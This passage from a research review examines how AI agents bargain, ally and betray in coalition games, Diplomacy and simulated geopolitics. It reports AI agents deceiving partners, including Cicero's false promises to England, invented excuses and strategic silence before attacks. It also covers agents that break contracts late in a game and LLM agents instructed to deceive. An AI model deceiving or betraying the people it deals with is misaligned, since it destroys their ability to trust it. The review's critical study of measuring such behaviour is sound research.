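After each refusal, the trained agents' game continued with probability $p$, so there was no known last round. For a player who cares only about expected reward, this is the same as multiplying the prize by $p$ after each refusal, so Propose-Accept is essentially Baron and Ferejohn's game with a discount factor of $p$. (Requiring every invited player to accept makes no difference in equilibrium, because proposers don't offer shares to players whose votes they don't need.) In the example with two large and three small players, the stationary equilibrium gives 2/7 to each large player and 1/7 to each small one when $p$ is close to 1. These shares are proportional to the weights and happen to lie within two percentage points of the Shapley values.

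Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*, explain why payoff shares can follow voting weights. If a player with two votes requires a larger share than two players with one vote each do together, proposers recruit the smaller players until the difference disappears. When everyone has the same chance to propose, however, the lightest players can earn more than their share of the weight from their own proposals alone. The Shapley value, by contrast, often gives heavy players more than their share of the weight.

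On the earlier board with weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the shares do not follow the weights. Under the stationary equilibrium, the four heavier players each expect

$$\frac{2}{10-p},\qquad\text{and the lightest expects}\qquad \frac{2-p}{10-p}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, these become the 22% and 11% calculated earlier. They are more equal than the Shapley values, but across the five players the two still have a correlation of 0.78. Agents that played this equilibrium perfectly would therefore seem to roughly follow the Shapley value, but with shares that were too equal. Bachrach and colleagues found this same pattern on unequal boards. They treat it as a deviation to be explained, but their protocol may reward it. Checking this would require the agents' shares on each board and the value of $p$.

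A game with a veto player shows how much $p$ can matter. Suppose the weights are 2, 1 and 1 and the quota is 3, so the heaviest player belongs to every winning coalition. Its Shapley value is 2/3. As Montero, in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, notes, a veto player takes everything in Baron and Ferejohn's model when delay costs almost nothing. For other values of $p$, its expected share is

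$$\frac{2-p}{6-5p}.$$

This is 1/3 when $p=0$, because whoever proposes takes everything, and rises to 1 as $p$ approaches 1. It equals the Shapley value only at $p=6/7$. An experimenter who happened to choose that value could find a perfect match and mistake it for evidence of fairness.

Expected payoffs also depend on who gets to propose. In an example from Montero, four players have weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, the quota is 5, and each player's chance of proposing is proportional to their weight. The heaviest player's expected share of the prize is 36% and each weight-2 player's is 29%, compared with Shapley values of 42% and 25%. The middle players do well because both the heaviest and the lightest need them to win.

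### Boards that separate the explanations

The following boards would distinguish the Shapley value from the alternatives better than random boards would. On the last one, the player with weight 1 can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so its Shapley value is zero. It can still propose a coalition that includes itself and keep whatever part of the payoff its partners don't require to agree.

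| Weights and quota | Player | Shapley value | Share by weight | Equilibrium, $p=0.5$ | Equilibrium, $p$ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9; quota 15 | Weight 9 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 22% |
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9; quota 15 | Weight 5 | 7% | 14% | 16% | 11% |
| 2, 1, 1; quota 3 | Weight 2 | 67% | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| 5, 5, 5, 1; quota 10 | Weight 1 | 0% | 6% | 18% | 10% |

An experimenter can also train separate groups with different values of $p$ on the same boards. If the agents have learned to divide fairly in Shapley's sense, their shares should not change with $p$, but if they have learned to exploit the protocol, the veto player's share should more than double between $p=0.5$ and $p$ near 1. The results should include the split in each game as well as the averages.

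### A re-implementation with three players

In *Deep reinforcement learning with emergent communication for coalitional negotiation games*, Chen, Yang and Su (2022) rebuilt Bachrach's learner for three-player voting games. They compared it with a new learner that remembers earlier rounds and tested both with the same kinds of scripted bots. Each player could attach a three-symbol message to its proposal, but the symbols had no fixed meaning and the messages were not binding.

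When two copies of the new learner played with one copy of Bachrach's, the new learners averaged 31.0 points each out of 100 and Bachrach's averaged 26.8. Two identical agents may find it easier to agree with each other, so this comparison alone does not show that the new learner bargains better. In games between three agents of different types, it still averaged 34.7 points, compared with 28.4 for Bachrach's learner. The Shapley-based bot averaged 26.7 and the weight-based bot 21.8. These bots had the same habit of refusing half of the offers that met their targets.

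Messages made the reinforcement learners more likely to leave a player out. Two-player coalitions made up 89.5% of their agreements with messages and 65.8% without. Messages also reduced the number of rounds needed to reach agreement. Chen and colleagues do not compare the learners' shares with the Shapley value, so their study replicates the training method but does not test the main finding.

### A game without votes

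In *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) moved the comparison to a game in which coalitions produce prizes of different sizes. Three delivery companies each have a depot and three customers. Companies that form a coalition can plan their routes together, and the prize is the reduction in their total travel cost. The agents see the locations of the depots and customers but not how much each coalition would save.

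The protocol resembles Propose-Accept, with up to ten rounds and a discount factor of 0.95. Okada's 1996 model predicts that agents in this setting will agree at once and split the savings equally within the coalition. The trained agents did almost exactly this, reaching agreement after an average of 1.03 rounds. Early in training, proposers demanded up to 90% of the savings, and they moved towards equal splits only after responders had learned to refuse.

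The agents' payoffs nevertheless tracked the Shapley values, with an $R^2$ of 0.76, and Mak and colleagues conclude that the outcomes are fair. One of their examples shows why this does not follow. All three companies together save 0.88, companies 1 and 2 save 0.76, companies 1 and 3 save 0.24, and companies 2 and 3 save 0.01. If savings are split equally, companies 1 and 2 do best by leaving out company 3, because they then get 0.38 each instead of 0.29.

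| Company | Equal split between 1 and 2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.08 |

The two columns are similar because companies that contribute little are left out and also have low Shapley values. But the split is equal even though company 1 contributes more than company 2, and excluding company 3 wastes 0.12 of the possible savings. Agents can therefore match the Shapley value fairly well while following a different rule.

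The size of the savings also inflates the match between payoffs and Shapley values. When the companies' delivery areas overlap more, joining forces saves more, so both tend to rise. This cannot happen in voting games, where the prize is fixed. The published error figures do not help to judge the fit, because a mean squared error of 0.08 and a mean absolute error of 0.01 together require at least one error of 8 or more, far larger than any possible saving. Mak and colleagues probably swapped the two. Dividing every payoff and Shapley value by that game's total savings would show how well the agents' shares match, regardless of the size of the prize.

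## Reinforcement-learning agents in Diplomacy

No one has worked out a prediction for Diplomacy to compare agents with, because the players have between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal combinations of orders each turn. Researchers have therefore judged Diplomacy agents mainly by how often they win, which does not show whether an agent's alliances helped or hindered it.

### Why self-play is not enough

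In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that trains only against copies of itself can find the strategy with the best worst case, given enough computing power. If the game is balanced, no opponent can then beat it on average. This guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, which has seven players, because the other six can combine against any one of them, just as two players in the three-player prize game can always shut out the third.

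Conventions are a further problem, because nothing in self-play leads agents to adopt the ones that people use. Suppose one group of agents treats a fleet in a certain sea as an offer of peace, and another group treats it as a threat. Either reading works among agents that share it, but an agent that moves between the groups will send its allies the wrong signal.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA, an agent that learned without any human games, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game poorly with agents other than itself. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes a similar problem in an agent that started from human play. Training its choice of moves made it stronger, but using those learned moves during further training easily led it away from strategies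 that work with people.

### From imitation to search

The first successful learning agents imitated human players. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network called DipNet to predict the moves in more than 150,000 human games. DipNet beat the best hand-written programs, but self-play improved it little.

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) improved on imitation learning in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Their agent samples candidate moves for itself and likely moves for the other six players. It tests each candidate against the same set of sampled opponent moves, uses a second network to estimate its prospects in each resulting position, and picks the candidate with the highest average estimate. The researchers then train the agent to imitate these improved choices and repeat the process. Some versions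 respond to a mixture of earlier opponents, because agents that respond only to the latest ones can cycle through the same strategies. The trained agents clearly beat DipNet, but an opponent that learned how they play could still exploit them.

Later agents searched for good moves while staying close to human play. If $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose move $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the move's expected value, each step of the search gives the move a probability

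$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more the agent departs from human habits in favor of higher-value moves. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.05 more. With $\lambda=0.1$ the agent plays B about 15% of the time, and with $\lambda=0.01$ about 94%. This approach produced Diplodocus, a very strong no-press agent.

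### Cooperation through support orders

A unit that supports another power's unit can do nothing else that turn, so repeated support in a no-press game looks like good evidence of an alliance. An order can also serve only as a signal. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Russia supporting an English attack from Paris to London, which is impossible under the rules but shows England whose side Russia is on.

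Such signals can also mislead. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus as Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, normally an act of war, but then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they needed no help. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. This is a single recollection, and the support may have been a product of the search with no plan behind it. Still, a researcher who counted only support orders would have recorded growing cooperation until the turn of the attack.

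Counting support orders also misses some cooperation. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France moves from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, while Germany also tries to enter Burgundy. If Italy attacks Marseilles, it cancels the French support and neither army enters Burgundy. This helps Germany even though Italy gave it no support order.

### Negotiating contracts

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, froze the trained networks of Anthony's agents and added a procedure for negotiating contracts. Each contract covered two players and only the next turn. The agents did not learn to negotiate, unlike those in Gifting, which learned to sign contracts.

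They tested two protocols. In the first, two agents could agree to a peace contract, which barred each from attacking the other's units or supply centres, or helping anyone else do so. The contract took effect if both proposed it. Each agent simulated the next turn with and without the contract, and proposed peace if it raised the agent's own chance of winning.

The second protocol let agents fix their exact moves. Each agent offered one contract to every other player, then chose a single contract from those it had offered or received. Two agents had a deal only if both chose the same contract, so agents competed for partners. They ranked contracts by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

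$$(d_1-d_1^0)(d_2-d_2^0),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the chances of winning under the contract and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are the chances without it.

Suppose one contract would raise both players' chances by 4 points, and another would raise the first player's by 3 and the second's by 5. The products of the gains are 16 and 15, so the pair chooses the equal contract. If the second player could gain 3 points from a deal with someone else, its gains over that deal would be only 1 and 2. The products would then be 4 and 6, and the pair would choose the contract that favours the second player. Each agent estimated such outside offers by repeatedly simulating which deals all the other pairs might make.

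Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts and others respond.

| Agent | What it does | Opponents | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every contract | Agents that cannot negotiate | Up to 2.49 times as often with move contracts, 1.56 times with peace |
| Simple Deviator | Signs, then ignores the contract | Baseline Negotiators | Significantly more often |
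| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will comply, and breaks the contract if that pays | Baseline Negotiators | Two to three times as often |
| Binary Negotiator | Refuses further deals with anyone who broke one with it | Conditional Deviators | Sometimes more often, otherwise only somewhat less |
| Sanctioning Agent | Also tries to make the breaker lose | Conditional Deviators | Much more often when Sanctioning Agents are the majority |
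| Learned Deviator | Waits for the best moment to break a contract | Six Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% more often with peace, 1.0% with move contracts |

The ratio of 2.49 in the first row does not separate the negotiators' gains from the outsider's losses. It presumably comes from games with six negotiators and one outsider, since the advantage grew with the number of negotiators. If the seven players' chances of winning add up to 1, each negotiator won about 15.6% of the time and the outsider 6.3%, compared with 14.3% each for equal players. Negotiation therefore helped each of the six only slightly, and most of the ratio comes from the outsider winning less often.

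### When betrayal pays

After another player breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent spends the rest of the game choosing moves to maximize its own chance of winning minus the breaker's. It will accept a loss in its own chance if the breaker's falls by more. This hurts the agent's own chances when many players break contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is not quite stable, since its members can gain slightly by breaking contracts themselves or by leaving the punishment to others.

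The Learned Deviator uses two thresholds. It keeps its contracts until breaking one offers a large enough immediate gain and its partners are too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the best. On average, the first break came at turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts and at turn 93 of 110 with move contracts. The deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract.

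Its overall advantage may be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues played somewhat more than 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds, so the ratio of win rates has a standard error of roughly 1.4%. Chance could produce an advantage of 1.0% or 1.7%, especially for the best of many settings.

The Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its move contracts. Kramár and colleagues reasonably call its communication almost entirely truthful, but keeping most contracts does not make an agent a safe ally. An agent that signed one contract a turn for 90 turns and broke only the last would keep 98.9% of its contracts and still betray someone in every game. These agents kept their contracts while their partners could still hurt them. To judge whether an agent is loyal, researchers should therefore look at how it behaves once its partners have become weak.

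### How Cicero planned and talked

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent that negotiates in ordinary English. Cicero combines a language model, trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, with a planner that searches for moves close to human play.

On each turn, Cicero works as follows:

1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and from its conversation with that player.
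2. It chooses its own best move against those predictions.
3. For each player it might write to, it picks the move that would help Cicero most, from among the moves that player could plausibly make.
4. The language model writes messages that fit this pair of moves.
5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan, or would help an opponent.

Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest plan when time runs out. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version of Cicero that was given the board but not the plan.

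Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, who did not know that one player was a program. The games had five-minute negotiations and ended at a fixed date. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero averaged 1.8 times that.

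### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany so. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

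These cases show that Cicero did deceive its allies. How often it did so is unclear, because Park and colleagues selected the examples and both betrayals of England come from one of 40 games. The girlfriend excuse looks more like imitation of human chat than part of a plan.

Cicero's design left several openings for such behaviour. The planner chose its moves for the current turn, but a model that imitated people supplied the moves it mentioned for later turns. A promise about next year therefore did not have to match anything the planner would do. Cicero could also change its plan after making a promise. In choosing its final move, it maximised

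$$u(a)+0.003\,\ln\tau(a),$$

where $u(a)$ is the move's expected value and $\tau(a)$ is how likely a person would be to play it after the same conversation. Suppose a promise makes the treacherous move a hundred times less likely than the loyal one. The penalty for treachery is then $0.003\times\ln 100\approx0.014$. If $u$ is a share of the score, Cicero would break the promise for anything more than 1.4 percentage points. When it predicted what others would do, it gave their conversations more weight than this, so it expected other players to be more bound by their words than it was.

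The filters also allowed Cicero to deceive by saying nothing. Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, explains in Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero planned to attack a player, an honest message would have warned the victim, so the filters rejected every candidate message and Cicero went silent. Afterwards it often falsely apologised for not having seen the player's message in time, and players frequently accepted the apology and kept cooperating. A test that compares each message with the plan behind it will miss the silence, which did much of the harm.

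### Separating tactics from cooperation

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its strength. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Those three sent either ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best condition gained 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero's tactics therefore seem to account for most of its success against copies of itself, though people may respond more to its messages.

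The researchers also ran 24 games in which people knew that some of their opponents were Cicero. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally strong. The average number of supply centres each power held at the end is better evidence. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 and people averaged 1.0. As Italy, which depends on careful coordination, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

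Players entered their planned moves before they negotiated so that persuasion could be measured. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient adopted a move that was not in its original plan.

| Sender | Recipient | Successful suggestions | Messages followed by a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
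| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. This may reflect distrust of Cicero as well as its lack of skill, because players became good at recognising it. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They also lied to Cicero nearly three times as often as to each other, in 5.3% of messages to Cicero and 2.0% of messages to people. These rates divide the lies by the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient. The published rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, divide by all the messages that people sent, which makes the difference appear sixfold.

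Cicero appears more faithful than people in the last column, but it also sent nearly twice as many messages per player. Per player per game, Cicero broke 1.3 commitments and people broke 1.4. Only about half of the breaks the program detected were real, and it could not detect broken promises of general friendship. The data therefore do not show whether Cicero was a more or less reliable ally than a person.

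### A language model trained towards equilibrium

DipLLM plays without messages. To build it, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose language model, to choose orders one unit at a time, based on the orders it had already given, so that it doesn't have to choose among all combinations at once. The training data came from games that DipNet played against itself. A search that stayed close to DipNet's human-like moves estimated the value of each order.

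DipLLM benefited from both training and choosing its orders one by one. Against six copies of DipNet, it scored 29.4% with both, 9.9% without training, and 0.8% with training but choosing all its orders at once. In a wider set of matches, each with one agent against six copies of another, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero 20.8%, and DORA 5.7%. Neither DipLLM nor Cicero used search during these games.

Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. They estimated the amount of Cicero's data from its processor use, because its makers had not published the figure. The comparison also leaves out the text Llama was trained on and the human games behind DipNet, so it does not show that equilibrium play can be learned from almost no human examples. The proof that the method approaches an equilibrium covers only two-player games.

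The results of the direct matches against Cicero are less clear. The main text reports a win rate above 14.3% for DipLLM even when Cicero used search, but a table in the appendix gives a win rate of 13.1% and a score of 16.7% for DipLLM without search. The text beside the table names DipNet as the opponent, probably by mistake, since DipLLM did far better against DipNet elsewhere. If the table is right, DipLLM often finished with many supply centres but won slightly less often than an equally strong player would.

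None of these results measures cooperation. Xu and colleagues do not count support between powers, and their one detailed example is a feint that helped DipLLM conquer France.

### What win rates hide

Testing one agent against six copies of another is convenient, but the copies share conventions. The single agent may lose because it cannot interpret their signals, or win because all six have the same weakness. Mixing several kinds of agent in one game and recording who supports whom would help distinguish these explanations.

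The scoring rule also affects whether alliances last. In many of these experiments, a game without a winner gives each player a share of the score proportional to the square of its number of supply centres. Suppose two allies hold 12 centres each and a third player holds 10. Each ally scores 37%. If one takes three centres from the other on the last turn, it scores 55% and its victim scores 20%, with no time to retaliate. A fixed end date, as in Cicero's games, therefore gives even previously loyal agents an incentive to betray their allies late in the game. Varying the end date without telling the players would show how much of that loyalty depends on fear of punishment.

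In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model increasingly described alliances in terms of a common enemy as it trained on Diplomacy. An experimenter could test whether these messages create alliances by replaying the same positions without them and counting how often the other player still gives support.

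## Language models in Diplomacy and simulated geopolitics

Researchers trained Cicero and DipLLM on Diplomacy games before testing them. With a suitable harness, researchers can compare many general-purpose language models without the expense of training each one to play, but the harness affects how loyal a model appears to be.

Richelieu, a 2024 agent that *Democratizing Diplomacy* cites as a forerunner, used self-play to improve a language model's game. *Welfare Diplomacy*, a 2023 variant, has players choose between military conquest and the welfare of their own population, so one power's gain need not be another's loss. Language models given only a prompt achieved high total welfare. Allies have much more reason to turn on each other in standard Diplomacy, where only one player can hold each centre.

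### From the board to text and back

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each turn works as follows:

1. The program describes every unit's surroundings, including adjacent regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres still to capture, with a path to each.
2. All the models write messages at the same time, either to chosen players or to everyone. They do this for a fixed number of rounds.
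3. Each model writes itself a private summary of what it has agreed to and whether it intends to comply. It also updates its ratings of the other powers.
4. Each model writes its orders in standard Diplomacy notation.
5. If an answer is late, unreadable or illegal, the program asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds its position.

The list of possible orders given to a model in step 4 includes the moves its units can make and the support they can give one another, but not the support they can give other powers' units. The model has to infer those orders from the map, so supporting an ally is harder than choosing a listed order for the same unit.

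Two powers often rate their relationship differently in step 3, so an alliance should count only if both sides report it. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other power did, while Llama 4 Maverick rated about 40% of its relationships higher. Even Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other power's rating in only 60% to 70% of cases.

Every (2025), an online publication that streamed dozens of games between leading models, reported that some full games lasted 36 hours. Testing one model over 20 games in *Democratizing Diplomacy* cost between $15 and $250. A cheaper method is to save one critical position and replay a single turn from it 30 to 120 times, which uses about an eightieth of the text of the same number of full games. This works well for testing whether a message wins support that turn, but it cannot show whether an alliance lasts.

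### Promise and betrayal rates

*Democratizing Diplomacy* measured betrayal by four models over eight games each. The model always played France, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves, and the games ended by 1925. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, it kept the one with the highest confidence. A second copy compared the promise with France's next orders and classified it as kept or broken.

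The table gives the share of promises each model broke. The last two columns combine the four rates, first using each model's own mix of promises and then using Kimi-K2's.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | Own mix | Kimi-K2's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% | 44% | 48% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% | 46% | 55% |
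| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% | 51% | 51% |

All four models broke most of their promises of support and joint attack but kept most of their promises of defence and neutrality. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models understand how much each promise would limit their strategy, and that they make promises that are easy to keep and break the most restrictive ones.

A more mundane explanation fits the data equally well. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires a specific order. With the original prompt, 59% of Mistral Small's orders were to hold, and a holding unit attacks nobody. A model that chose its orders without regard to its promises would produce much the same pattern. Some promises of neutrality are also impossible to break, such as one from France to a power whose units are out of reach. The models broke more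 promises to their immediate neighbours, perhaps only because those neighbours were within reach.

The definition of a promise was also loose. The first judge's instructions counted "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so if France proposed a joint attack and dropped the plan after the other player refused, the judges could record a betrayal. Conditional promises carry the same risk, because the second judge's instructions focus on what the sender did, not on whether the recipient met the condition. Kulkarni and colleagues counted only agreements on specific orders, so the 76% they found for people is hard to compare with these rates.

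Kimi-K2's ranking as the least reliable model depends on the kinds of promises it made. Nearly half of its promises were of joint attacks, compared with 5% of Mistral Small's. If both had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises, Mistral Small would have broken more of them, though this reversal is uncertain because Mistral Small promised few joint attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest rate of broken promises with either mix.

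The check on the judges was also weak. Three copies of GPT-4o, differing only in how much randomness they used, labelled 50 messages and agreed 84% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement, Cohen's kappa, was 0.5, which implies that they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance. Agreement among copies of one model also doesn't show that a person would agree with their labels.

### Whether negotiation helps

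Negotiation could weaken a strong player by distracting it or by tying it to its allies. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give some support to the first possibility in *SPIN-Bench*, a set of tests ranging from planning puzzles to Diplomacy. They report that large-scale social interaction can make the reasoning of OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, less coherent. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so the problem may have shrunk.

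*SPIN-Bench* also measures negotiation more directly than win rates do. A language model labels the messages for features such as whether the other player accepted a proposal, whether the deal would benefit both sides and whether the sender considered the other player's point of view. These measures can show that a model is good at finding partners even if it loses the game through poor tactics.

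*Democratizing Diplomacy* provides evidence for the second possibility. It compared OpenAI's o3 with Kimi-K2, each playing France against six copies of a small model. A model's score was roughly the number of years it survived plus its supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 without messages (p = 0.021), but only 0.65 points more with them (p = 0.79). Other players had a better opinion of o3 than of Kimi-K2, so o3 may have been reluctant to take territory from its friends.

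A significant lead in one condition and an insignificant one in the other do not show that negotiation caused the difference. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points, so the lead shrank by 2.45 points with a standard error of about 2.7, which chance could easily explain. A better test would be to count how often o3 declined to take an ally's undefended centre, and compare that with the same position in a game without messages.

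A simpler board game gives clearer evidence that negotiation can help. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the conquest game Risk for four players. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two of the four regions and sees only its own territories and those bordering them. Players can hold one private conversation per turn, but the rules do not enforce deals. They can also send troops to another player's territory, even if the two are not neighbours.

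When one agent could not negotiate, it won 20 of 162 games, compared with 36 for an ordinary agent in the same starting positions (p = 0.013). Because the other three could still negotiate with one another, the result shows that being shut out of negotiations puts an agent at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that everyone gains when all four can talk. O'Neill and colleagues also tested an agent told to deal with only one opponent. It won 27 games, and the difference from the ordinary agent's 36 could be due to chance. It kept 77% of its agreements, compared with 71% for the ordinary agent.

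### People and models as partners

O'Neill and colleagues also recruited 40 people from their university, who played 82 games. In each game, one person played against three language-model agents. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with an agent in the person's seat. The table's figures for the average agent come from a mixture of six models of varying strength.

| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
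|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People bargained harder and rarely promised troops. According to the paper's abstract, people were significantly less reliable than language-model agents, but the difference was significant only in the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the average agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

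Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average agent but deceived its partners more often. A player can mislead a partner without breaking a deal, for example by hiding that their goals conflict. When the researchers told agents to deceive where necessary, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 71% to 62%. Counting only broken agreements would have missed most of the change. However, the deception figures come from the agents' written reasoning, and an agent told to deceive will naturally write about deception more.

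Agents with this instruction won 53 of 162 games instead of 36 (p = 0.017). Telling agents to negotiate more aggressively raised wins to 50, as did telling them to seek more support. These gains are promising, but none of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five changes. The opponents were also language models that usually accepted the first offer. Deception might help less against people, who had more doubts about the deals they were offered.

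Agents kept more agreements in this game than the four models did in Diplomacy, perhaps partly because sending troops takes one simple action, while Diplomacy requires a correctly written order that fits the partner's move. But the models were also newer and the definitions of an agreement differed, so comparing the rates cannot show whether the simpler action made a difference.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares what people and models write. It sorts messages into eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about third parties, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, expressing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. In games between people, players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing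 moves. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These correlations don't show that the tactics cause success, because a player with good prospects attracts more partners and has more to discuss with them. Winners used more of the tactics than losers with the same number of centres, but players with equal holdings can still have very different prospects.

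The researchers then took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three small open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write the next reply. The model whose training had focused on math and coding differed most from people. All three were particularly bad at matching how people reassured others and expressed personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 human messages brought the models closer to people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies.

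Whether this makes a model a better ally is unknown, because the models wrote single replies and never played a game. The training messages all came from turns after which the sender gained centres, and players can gain centres by betraying a friend. Some of the friendly messages the models learned to imitate may therefore have come just before an attack. Niculae and colleagues also found that future betrayers sound more positive, which is another reason not to treat human-like warmth as a sign of loyalty.

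### Alliances in simulated world politics

Simulations with real countries are harder to interpret because a model's training data already describes who is allied with whom. If a model playing Japan sides with the United States, the choice may be based on the situation in the simulation, or it may repeat the alliance described in the training data.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students in four exercises: a Middle East crisis, a dispute involving the United States, China and Taiwan, tensions in the Arctic, and an American wildfire. Each student group played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

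In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the second, the range fell to 16% to 33%. Random choices from menus of this size would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round results provide little evidence that the models could predict the students' choices. It is also unclear what a good score would be, because a second group of students might have chosen differently, and how often student groups agree with each other is unknown.

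The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, but every model chose significantly more severe actions from one round to the next. The second menu may have offered harsher options. Even so, cooperative explanations are not enough to identify a cooperative actor. Solopova and colleagues also did not measure alliances. Their categories include multilateral cooperation, but a country could praise its partners while choosing from its own menu without forming a coalition.

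An experiment on alliances would need to let countries offer and refuse commitments, and record what each did when a commitment became costly. It would also have to separate recall from strategy. Replacing the countries' names with neutral ones helps, but a model may still recognise the situation from a description of its geography, armies and grievances. Swapping the names while keeping everything else the same would reveal more. Suppose country A has a strong neighbour to fear and a distant power that could protect it. If A seeks protection whatever its name, the model is responding to the situation. If A does so when it is called Japan but not when it is called Russia, its choice depends largely on the name.

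The same test would be useful in Diplomacy, which uses real countries on a familiar map. A model may have read that England and France often quarrel over the Channel, or which powers should ally at the start. Swapping the labels of two powers would show whether models choose allies by name or by position. O'Neill and colleagues reduced this problem by using invented place names on their map.

Crisis games between two powers do not show how agents form or change alliances. One scenario in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) concerns an alliance that is falling apart, but neither of the two players can change partners.

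### Telling betrayal from error

The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the orders in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. At a 10% rejection rate, a promise that takes two orders to carry out would fail 19% of the time even if the model tried to keep it. The problem is probably worse for support, which models seldom ordered and often got wrong. Only about half of the legal orders to support a move succeeded. Some failed because an enemy attacked the supporting unit, and others because the order had no effect.

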